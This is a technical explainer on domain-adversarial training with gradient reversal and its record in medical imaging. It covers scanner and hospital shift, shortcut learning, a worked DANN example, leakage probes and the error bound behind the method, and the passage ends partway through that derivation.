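# Domain-adversarial training for robustness to distribution shift, and its track record in medical imaging

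## Why models fail on images from a new hospital or device

Domain-adversarial training aims to make a neural network trained on data from one source work on data from another. In medical imaging, the sources are mostly hospitals and scanners. A network that performs well on X-rays, tissue slides or eye scans from the hospital that supplied its training images often performs worse on images from elsewhere. The method tries to prevent this by training the network to do its medical task using information that does not reveal where an image came from.

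The problem is common. Three researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng, gathered 83 published studies that had tested radiology algorithms on outside data. Of the 86 algorithms in those studies, over 80% did worse on the outside images and 24% did substantially worse, according to a trade-press account, AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

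### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its larger part, the feature extractor, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. A small final part, the task predictor, turns the features into a probability, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

The training program processes labelled images in small batches. For each batch, it computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answers. It then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. This procedure doesn't specify which features to use, so the model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to disease.

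Developers usually split their images by patient into a training set, a tuning set (for deciding when to stop training) and a test set. If all three come from the same hospital, a good test score is evidence only that the model will work on new patients at that hospital.

The ordinary way to train on images from several hospitals is to pool them and minimise the average loss, which is formally called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and here called plain training. Developers often add data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026), Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues rotated each training image by up to 10 degrees, rescaled it by up to 10%, shifted it by up to 5% and slightly changed its brightness and contrast. Both techniques take little extra work, so domain-adversarial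 training has to beat them to be worth the trouble.

### The scores

A classifier outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as "disease". Some common performance metrics depend on that threshold.

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged.
- AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also AUROC) is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one. It needs no threshold; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
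- F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives. It ignores the healthy cases that the model got right.
- Dice measures how well a predicted outline, say of a tumour, matches the true one: twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas.

A model can keep most of its AUC at a new hospital and still be useless there because its old decision threshold no longer fits. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one network had the best score in its group on the American chest X-ray collection its training images came from. On a second American collection, its sensitivity was 0.001 and its specificity 0.999, so it labeled almost everyone healthy. Across the study, F1 fell much more sharply than AUC.

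### What differs between two hospitals

A domain is a source of images with its own distribution, such as one hospital (a site) or one scanner model (a device). The labelled training images come from the source domain, and the model is meant to work on images from the target domain. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Three kinds of shift matter here.

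Images from a new hospital or device can look different because laboratories stain tissue with different recipes, scanners render colour differently, and MRI operators choose different timings. Software upgrades can change images too. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected settings from 498 British breast X-ray machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. They cite an earlier study in which an upgrade altered the sharpness of mammograms by a barely visible amount, after which an AI reader recalled about four times as many cases. Differences between patients can also affect how images look. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of uneven referral policies for ultrasound, which lead doctors in one place to scan patients at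 a later stage of the same disease.

Disease can be more common in one dataset than in another, which is called prevalence shift. In the Newfoundland screening data that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues used, 149 of the 5,997 exams have a suspicious finding. That is about 2.5%, although the paper reports 1.29%. Either rate is far lower than in the two public collections that the team added, which contain no normal screening exams.

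Labelling can differ between sites. In another example from Jones and Glocker, a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately in some languages than in others, so the same image could get a different label depending on where the radiologist wrote the report.

These shifts need different remedies but tend to occur together. Domain-adversarial training is aimed at the first kind, and it can make the model worse when disease rates also differ between domains.

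### How large the drop is

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, took seven public datasets, divided each by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on each half and tested it on both. They repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. The AUC was lower on the other manufacturer's images in 10 of the 13 comparisons that they tabulate. The average loss was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and about 0.02 for CT, a pattern that they put down to CT being the most standardised of the three. A selection:

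| Images | Training scanners | AUC, same make | AUC, other make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Prostate MRI | Other makes | 0.692 | 0.657 |
| Breast MRI | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 |
| Breast MRI | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| Chest X-ray | Maker "5" | 0.917 | 0.801 |
| Chest X-ray | Maker "3" | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| Lung CT | GE | 0.932 | 0.900 |

The model in the first row is reduced to guessing, but changing scanners explains only part of the 0.286 drop. A network trained on the non-Siemens images reaches only 0.692 on them, so those images are harder to classify or their labels are noisier. That accounts for about 0.10 of the drop. The other 0.19 or so comes from the mismatch between training and test scanners, and is the most that a method for handling shift can hope to recover.

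Human readers can also do worse on images from outside hospitals. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, the model's AUC fell from 0.953 on its own hospitals' cases to between 0.803 and 0.809 on two outside sets. For five radiologists reading the same sets, it fell from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670, so some of the outside cases were evidently difficult.

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the device by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. They tested 14 feature extractors, 13 of them pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of tissue images and reused for many tasks. AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the predicted probabilities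 changed, so a fixed threshold would give different diagnoses for the same tissue. Agreement between the diagnoses from the five scanners' images ranged from about 0.4 for the worst combination of model and task to 0.85 for the best, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bigger and newer models were not reliably more consistent across scanners.

Changing a model's decision threshold can be enough to correct for this sort of shift. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system silently alongside the normal work of two British screening services. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader, although its AUC was still 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective test. Moving the threshold brought the system's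 rates down to 6.7% and 10% without retraining.

Adjusting the decision threshold does not fix every drop in performance. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained classifiers to distinguish 14 soft-tissue tumours using slides stained at one London hospital, then tested them on slides from 74 institutions, all digitised on the same make of scanner. Mean accuracy per tumour type fell from 0.939 to 0.842 with the foundation model UNI-v2 and from 0.821 to 0.466 with ResNet50, an older general-purpose network. Adding 121 labelled slides from the wider group to the training set significantly improved four of the seven models. For outlining brain tumours after surgery, Crisan and Borza (2026), in *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention*, report a Dice score about 7 points lower on an outside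 hospital's scans. The drop was 14.7 points with a different loss function, so ordinary design choices can affect performance as much as a change of hospital.

Augmenting the training images is the obvious first defence, but the changes have to resemble the shift. Guo and colleagues found that adding random noise did not improve performance on the other manufacturer's scanners.

### The hospital as a clue to the disease

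A model can also do worse on a new scanner's images because they lack a clue it should never have used. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the standard demonstration, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The gap was partly real, since most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. It was also partly due to labelling, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility.

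Networks trained on images from either NIH or Mount Sinai performed worse at the other hospital. The NIH network had an AUC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training.

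Most of the joint network's gain came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, no better than the single-hospital networks. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861 on the same test, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other cases came from NIH. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. Another 25% of the time, both are from the same hospital and the tie counts as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

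For this to work, the network must be able to tell the hospitals apart, and it can. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have been enough, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from nearly three quarters of the regions in an average image, each taken alone. A network also separated images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error, and the researchers learned only afterwards that the two used scanners from different makers.

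To test whether the difference in disease rates caused this, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia always at 5% overall. When both hospitals had 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The skew clearly inflated the score at the training hospitals. Its harm in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the error margins overlap, though all four skewed training sets led to lower scores there than the balanced one. However, the original joint network, despite its shortcut, scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network (0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756), again with wide error margins. The additional data may have helped it in Indiana while the shortcut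 inflated its score at the training hospitals.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues found a more severe case in mammography. A classifier trained on the Newfoundland screening data alone reached an AUC of 0.737. Adding abnormal cases from the two public collections lowered the AUC to between 0.620 and 0.644 on the same Newfoundland test images, although more abnormal examples should help when suspicious exams are so rare. Every normal training image came from Newfoundland, so every training image from elsewhere was abnormal. A simple classifier could also identify an image's collection from the features of the same pretrained extractor, which the team had left unchanged, with an AUC of 0.9998 even after identical preprocessing. The cancer classifier could therefore have used an image's source as a sign of abnormality, though the team did not show directly that it did.

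### With target images or without

If the features contained no information about which hospital an image came from, the task predictor could not use the hospital as a clue. Developers try to learn such features in two settings, which differ in what data they have from the target hospital or device.

In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers have labelled source images and unlabelled images from the target domain. This is realistic when a hospital has a full archive but its experts have no time to label it. The network can adjust to the particular scanner it will be used with. In domain generalisation, developers have labelled images from several domains but none from the target, as when a company sells one product to hospitals it has never dealt with.

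*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal of domain generalisation as finding the predictor with the lowest worst-case expected loss across all hospitals, including those that supplied no data. Plain training instead minimises the average loss over the pooled images of the training hospitals. Nobody can compute the worst case over all hospitals, so researchers leave one hospital out of training and test there. They must also leave it out of tuning, because if its labels help to choose the settings, the score no longer measures performance at a new hospital.

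Study titles don't reliably show which setting was used. *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision* (2026) has "generalization" in its title, but its method uses unlabelled target images. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) combines both settings. Its domain-adversarial model adapts to unlabelled slides from one collection and is then tested on slides from a hospital that supplied none for training.

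## How gradient reversal trains a network to hide the source

Gradient reversal is the standard way to learn features that do not reveal an image's domain. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), also on unsupervised domain adaptation, added theory and experiments and called the result a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN.

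### Three networks and one objective

Domain-adversarial training keeps the feature extractor and task predictor of an ordinary classifier and adds a third network, the domain classifier, which takes the same features as the task predictor and outputs q, the probability that the image came from the target domain. Its loss is −ln q for a target image and −ln(1 − q) for a source image. If it outputs 0.5 for every image, its loss is 0.693 per image. It needs no medical labels, because the developers know where each image came from.

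The whole method is a search for a particular point of one function:

E = (mean task loss on source images) − λ × (mean domain loss on source images + mean domain loss on target images)

The adversarial weight λ sets how much hiding the domain matters relative to doing the task. The feature extractor and task predictor are trained to minimise E, which means a low task loss and a high domain loss. The domain classifier is trained to maximise E. Because the domain loss has a minus sign in E, this means minimising that loss, so the classifier learns to recognise domains as well as it can. A set of parameters that meets both conditions is called a saddle point because, like a mountain pass, it is a low point in one direction and a high point in the other.

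Write θ_f, θ_y and θ_d for the parameters of the feature extractor, task predictor and domain classifier, L_y and L_d for the task and domain losses, and μ for the step size. Ganin and colleagues search for the saddle point with three updates, repeated for batch after batch:

- θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
- θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- θ_d ← θ_d − μ λ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The second and third rules are ordinary gradient descent. The first has a minus sign where ordinary training on the sum of the two losses would have a plus. With a plus, the feature extractor would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart.

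### The reversal layer

Standard software computes gradients by backpropagation. It runs the network forward to get the loss, then works back towards the input, with each layer passing a gradient to the layer before it. Ganin and Lempitsky got the minus sign by placing an extra layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer has no parameters to learn. It returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. No real function behaves this way, since the derivative of the identity is 1, but a programmer can define the two behaviours separately in a few lines. The usual training procedure then carries out all three updates.

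The two papers put λ in different places. In the earlier one, the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, and the domain classifier trains at its full learning rate. In the later one, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ scales the domain loss, so a λ below 1 also slows the domain classifier. In their image experiments, however, Ganin and colleagues kept λ at 1 for the domain classifier, which is equivalent to the earlier version. The later paper also prints a minus sign before the domain term in the combined loss that includes the reversal layer, which, taken literally, would cancel the reversal. The earlier paper has the correct plus sign.

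After training, developers discard the domain classifier, so the finished model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

### One step by hand

Suppose an image is a single number x. The feature extractor has one parameter, w = 1, and outputs the feature w·x. The domain classifier also has one parameter, u = 1, and outputs q = σ(u·w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Every source image has x = 0, so its feature is 0 for any w. One target image has x = 2.

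In the forward pass, the feature of the target image is 2, so the classifier gives the correct domain a probability of q = σ(2) = 0.881. Its loss is therefore low, at −ln 0.881 = 0.127. In the backward pass, the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is (0.881 − 1) × u = −0.119. Multiplying by x gives the gradient with respect to w, which is −0.238. This is negative, so a larger w would lower the domain loss.

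With a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves w to 1 − 0.1 × (−0.238) = 1.024. The feature grows to 2.048, q rises to 0.886, and the domain becomes slightly easier to recognise. With λ = 1, a reversal layer changes the −0.119 to +0.119 during backpropagation, so the gradient that reaches w is +0.238 and w moves to 0.976. The feature shrinks to 1.952 and q falls to 0.876.

The domain classifier learns during the same step. Its gradient with respect to u is also −0.238, and no reversal applies to it, so u rises to 1.024. The product of the new u and the new w is 0.9994, which means that the classifier has made up for almost everything that the feature extractor hid. Repeating the step gives this:

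| Steps | w | u | q for the target image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| 22 | −0.09 | 1.44 | 0.43 |

As w shrinks, the feature also loses task information. Suppose a sick target patient has x = 3 and a healthy one has x = 2. Their features differ by 1 at the start and by 0.16 after 20 steps. The task predictor could compensate for a small w with larger weights, but if w reached 0, both patients would have the feature 0 and no predictor could tell them apart.

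Only the task loss can prevent this. If its gradient with respect to w were also −0.238, the first update would be w ← 1 − 0.1 × (−0.238 + λ × 0.238). At λ = 1 the two terms cancel and w stays at 1. At λ = 2, w shrinks to 0.976 despite the task loss. A real feature extractor outputs hundreds of numbers, so it can drop those that reveal the scanner and keep those that show the disease, but the conflict remains for any numbers that do both.

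### Setting the adversarial weight

Early in training the domain classifier knows nothing, and its reversed gradients are noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ gradually. If p is the share of training completed, from 0 to 1, then

λ(p) = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.5, so the adversary is near full strength for the second half of training. The authors did not tune the constant 10.

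Developers cannot choose λ by checking accuracy on the target domain, since they have no labels there. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. For each λ, they trained a model from source to target, used it to label the target images, and then trained a second model from those predicted labels back to the source. They scored the λ by the second model's error on held-out source images, whose true labels they had. Ganin and Lempitsky also suggest a quicker check, looking for low task error on the source and high domain classifier error. This check assumes that the domain information is gone if the domain classifier fails, which later work disproved.

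### The first results

Ganin and colleagues started with a toy problem in which a network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The source had 150 labelled points in each crescent, and the target was a fresh, unlabelled sample of 300 points, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network and a domain-adversarial one each had one hidden layer of 15 units. The ordinary network separated the source points but misclassified some of the rotated ones, while the domain-adversarial network, with λ = 6, classified every point in both domains correctly. Many of the ordinary network's hidden units encoded the rotation angle, but the domain-adversarial network had no such units.

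DANN helped much less on Amazon product reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones after training on reviews of a different kind of product. Across 12 pairs of product types, it beat an otherwise identical network nine times, tied once and lost twice. Ganin and colleagues put the probability that DANN is significantly better at 0.87, but its average gain in accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points.

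The method became known for its image results. In the table, plain training uses only the source images, and the last column shows how well the same network does when trained on labelled target images.

| Source → target | Plain training | DANN | Labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) → the same kind of digits blended into colour photos (MNIST-M) | 0.523 | 0.767 | 0.960 |
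| Computer-generated numbers → photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 0.867 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| House numbers (SVHN) → handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.549 | 0.739 | 0.994 |
| Computer-generated road signs → photographed road signs | 0.790 | 0.887 | 0.998 |

DANN closed between 43% and 80% of the gap to a network trained on labelled target images, but the figures are not very stable. The gain from house numbers to handwritten digits was 12 points in the earlier paper and 19 in the later one. On photographs of office objects, accuracy rose from 0.642 to 0.730 when the source was Amazon product pictures and the target was webcam images, but by less than 1.5 points on two easier pairs. In the office experiment, the team trained on the unlabelled target images and then tested on the same images, which resembles a hospital working through its archive more than one diagnosing new patients.

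Adaptation failed in the reverse direction of the third row. A network trained on handwritten digits reached an accuracy of about 0.25 on house numbers, and adaptation did not improve it. Ganin and colleagues point to the features before adaptation as the reason. A network trained on house numbers already mixed the features of the two domains, while one trained on handwritten digits kept them far apart. In this experiment, the method helped only when the source was the more varied domain.

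Ciga, Chen and Martel (2019) repeated the digit experiments in *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks*, using a small two-layer network and ten runs per setting. DANN raised accuracy on the photo-blended digits from 58% to 90.8%, a larger gain than in the original experiments. From handwritten digits to house numbers, accuracy barely changed, from 27.9% without adaptation to 27.7% with it. From house numbers to handwritten digits, where Ganin and colleagues had gained 19 points, DANN cut accuracy from 77% to 46.1%. Ciga and colleagues had changed the network and left out the gradual schedule for λ, and they warn against comparing their figures with the original ones. Still, the same method on the same pair of datasets can help a lot or do serious harm depending on the implementation.

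### More than two domains

Almost the same set-up works for domain generalisation. The domain classifier has one output per training hospital, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the correct hospital. Every image then counts towards both the task loss and the domain loss. *ClinRAG-GRAPH* (2026), a system that predicts from breast MRI and clinical data whether treatment will eliminate a tumour, has one output per medical centre, a reversal layer and a λ of 0.05, a twentieth of the final value in the digit experiments. The number of domains can be large. In *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, Jung and Kim (2020) trained a speech synthesiser with a classifier over 1,151 speakers, so that the synthesiser's representation of the text would not depend on who had read it aloud.

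The domain classifier's chance level depends on the number of domains and their sizes. With five hospitals supplying equal numbers of images, a classifier that has learned nothing has a loss of ln 5 = 1.61 and an accuracy of 20%. If one hospital supplies 80% of the images, always naming that hospital gives 80% accuracy, so high accuracy there does not show that the features reveal the domain.

The objective E covers only the hospitals in the training set. Features that hide which of five hospitals an image came from may still look unusual for images from a sixth, and E does not penalise that. Hiding the domain across all patients also causes problems when disease rates differ between hospitals, so some variants hide it separately within each class.

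### Where to attach the domain classifier

The domain classifier usually takes its input from one of the last layers, just before the task predictor. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest choosing the layer by measuring the distance between the two domains' average features. Their domain classifier has two hidden layers of 1,024 units in most experiments and one of 100 units for the handwritten digits, a design they call "somewhat arbitrary". The theory behind the method does require the domain classifier to be able to represent at least every function that the task predictor can.

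Ciga and colleagues argue that a single domain classifier near the end is too weak for a deep network. The reversed gradient fades as it travels back, so early layers may keep extracting scanner-specific patterns that later layers must waste capacity removing. A large network can also match the two domains by transforming the target images arbitrarily, for example by mapping sick patients onto healthy ones. They propose adding a small domain classifier at the end of every block of layers instead.

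In the two-layer digit network, the extra classifiers made little difference on the photo-blended digits (90.5% against 90.8%). From house numbers to handwritten digits, they raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.8%, still far below the 77% without adaptation. On a public challenge to mark cancerous regions in breast tissue slides, the score was 0.63 without adaptation, 0.65 with one domain classifier and 0.68 with one per block, but these differences are small for a test set of ten slides. The best evidence for the design comes from a network of 116 million parameters, in which DANN failed to converge in one of two chest X-ray experiments, while the version with a classifier in every block converged in both.

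### Why training can be unstable

Even in the hand-worked example, the updates don't lead to the saddle point at w = 0 and u = 0. They carry w past zero into negative values, and the two parameters then circle the saddle point, drifting slightly outwards with every step. Ordinary training has one loss that tends to fall, so developers can stop when it levels off. With gradient reversal, the domain loss can rise and fall indefinitely, so the final model depends partly on when training stops.

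A single unusual image can also disrupt training. If a target image in the example had x = −20, the domain classifier would be almost certain that it came from the source, the gradient with respect to w would be 20 instead of −0.238, and one reversed step would move w from 1 to 3. Jung and Kim avoided this with gradient clipping, which capped the size of the gradient at 0.1, so the same image would move w by only 0.01.

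The opposite problem arises when the domains are very easy to tell apart. For a target image with x = 10, the classifier is almost certain and correct, and the gradient with respect to w is only −0.0005. The reversed gradient is therefore weakest when the features reveal the domain most clearly. Ganin and Lempitsky tried replacing the reversed loss with an ordinary domain loss computed on swapped domain labels, which gives a strong gradient here, but they saw no significant improvement. Other groups, including some who work on brain MRI, drop the reversal layer and alternate between training the domain classifier and training the features to make its output uninformative.

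A large λ can stop the network from learning its main task. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding the author's race. At λ = 5, its accuracy on the main task was 50%, no better than guessing. With five domain classifiers, main-task accuracy stayed at chance for five passes through the data before improving, and with ten classifiers it never improved.

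### Checking whether the domain is really hidden

The same study by Elazar and Goldberg showed why a domain classifier's failure during training is weak evidence that the features are free of domain information. They used a leakage probe, in which the researcher freezes the trained feature extractor, computes the features of a set of images or texts, and trains a new classifier to recognise the domain from them. If the new classifier beats chance on unseen examples, the features still contain domain information.

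In their case the "domain" was a trait of the tweet's author, and they balanced the data so that chance was 50%. During training, the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around 50% as intended, and after 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%. A fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The other combinations of main task and hidden trait gave similar results. (The "mention" task is to detect whether a tweet addresses another user.)

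| Main task, hidden trait | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, with adversary | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but very little for gender and age. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of λ and several adversaries at once. The best result for sentiment and race was 54.8%, with five adversaries. No single setting worked best across the tasks.

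In the hand-worked example, q for the target image is 0.43 after 22 steps, so the domain classifier now takes it for a source image. The features still contain the domain information, because the target image's feature is −0.18 and every source image's feature is 0. A new classifier would learn a negative u and separate the two domains perfectly. The old one fails because the features have just moved in the direction that defeats its current parameters.

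A second explanation does not depend on timing. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves, for a simplified setting with linear classifiers, that the adversary can have the same accuracy whether the feature extractor keeps the unwanted information or removes it. The extractor that keeps it can also do better on the main task, so training favors it.

Probes can also mislead. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study that Elazar joined, tested the probes for age and gender on other text. The probes still reached 53.5% and 53.7% on new tweets from the original collection, written by people who did not appear in the training data. On other Twitter samples, blogs, reviews and social media posts, they mostly fell to around 50%, though one score was 55.1%. The probes had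 largely learned quirks of one data sample. The study did not retest race, where the leak was largest. A probe used on hospital data therefore needs testing on patients who appear in neither its own training data nor the network's.

Later studies found the same leak in other kinds of data:

- *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could still extract supposedly suppressed properties of text. Larger adversaries sometimes reduced the leak, but the best size depended on the task.
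- Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted the age of mice from gene activity. The domain loss rose and then settled, just as it should, yet a classifier trained afterwards could recover the hidden attributes.
- Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, trained 13 networks with gradient reversal on two collections of skin photographs. Fresh probes told the collections apart with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81, from features of only 16 numbers.
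- In chest X-rays, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, found that reversal lowered a probe's accuracy from 0.989 to 0.850, where chance is 0.50.

A probe may succeed partly by detecting the mix of diseases instead of the scanner. If one skin collection contains more melanomas, a probe can use signs of melanoma to guess the collection. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) controls for this in images of white blood cells from four scanners. It uses 79 images of each cell type from each scanner, so that cell type carries no information about the scanner, and repeats the test within one cell type at a time. A probe trained on shuffled scanner labels confirmed the chance level of 0.25. With the real labels, the probe identified the scanner with a mean accuracy of 0.997, and 0.990 within a single cell type. These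 networks were pretrained without adversarial training, so the figures show how much scanner information such training would have to hide.

The probe also has to be new and trained on the altered data. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) examines methods that alter brain MRI scans to look as if they came from one site. The accuracy of probes trained on the unaltered scans dropped from 0.92 to between 0.33 and 0.45 on the altered ones. Researchers would usually count this as success, but the site was still recoverable, and blurring the images was enough to make such a probe fail. A probe that used only the distribution of brightness values within the brain scored 0.10 when trained on unaltered scans and 0.48 when trained on altered ones.

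A successful probe doesn't prove that the task predictor uses the domain information. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of probe and found that most well-known removal methods fail. But they also point out that features can reveal a patient's group simply because the disease is more common in that group.

Ganin and colleagues ran their own probe on the Amazon reviews. They trained new linear classifiers to tell the two product types apart, took the lowest error ε on held-out reviews, and converted it into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier is guessing and 2 if it is always right. The distance was clearly smaller for DANN's features than for those of an ordinary network. It is a proxy for a quantity in the mathematical bound on target error from which they derived the method.

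## The error bound behind the method

The distance that Ganin and colleagues computed from their probes comes from a theory that predates gradient reversal. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked when a classifier trained on one domain (the source) will work on another (the target). They showed that the target error is at most the sum of the classifier's source error, the distance between the two domains, and β, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier can reach. Domain-adversarial training tries to lower the first two terms.

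### Measuring the distance between two domains

The theory deals with yes-or-no classifiers. One way to compare two domains is to pick a set of possible images, compare the share of source images and the share of target images that fall in it, and search for the set with the largest gap. But no finite sample is enough to estimate that gap for arbitrary distributions, and it includes differences that no classifier under consideration could pick up. Ben-David and colleagues therefore limit the search to sets that a classifier from a chosen family H can mark out:

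d_H(S, T) = 2 × the largest value, over all h in H, of |P_S(h = 1) − P_T(h = 1)|

Here P_S(h = 1) and P_T(h = 1) are the shares of source and target images for which h outputs 1. This distance, the H-divergence, is 0 if every classifier in the family outputs 1 equally often in both domains, and 2 if some classifier outputs 1 for every image from one domain and none from the other. Its value depends on the family. Two scanners whose images differ only in fine texture are at distance 0 for classifiers that use only average brightness, but could be at distance 2 for a deep network.

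Finding the largest gap amounts to training a domain classifier. If h answers yes for "target", the gap is 1 minus its error rate on source images minus its error rate on target images. With e as the average of the two error rates, the distance is 2(1 − 2e):

| Domain classifier's error e | Distance 2(1 − 2e) |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.96 |

The error rates on the two hospitals' images need equal weight. Otherwise, a classifier that always predicts the hospital with 80% of the images would give a distance of 1.2 instead of 0.

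In Bouaziz and Chebouba's chest X-ray experiment, gradient reversal cut the distance on this scale only from 1.96 to 1.40, so the two sites were still much closer to fully distinguishable than to identical.

Even approximating the best linear domain classifier is computationally intractable in general, so researchers train a classifier and use its error to estimate how much the domains differ. The trained classifier can miss differences that the best one would find, which makes the estimate too low. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proposed this shortcut in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and warned that it does not give a valid upper bound on the target error.

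### The bound, step by step

Let R_S(h) and R_T(h) be the shares of source and target images that a classifier h misclassifies. Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest sum of the two errors, so β = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*). The proof uses h* only as a reference point, so there is no need to find it.

1. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So R_T(h) is at most R_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on target images.
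2. That rate can exceed their rate of disagreement on source images, but only by as much as the two domains differ.
3. On source images, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + β

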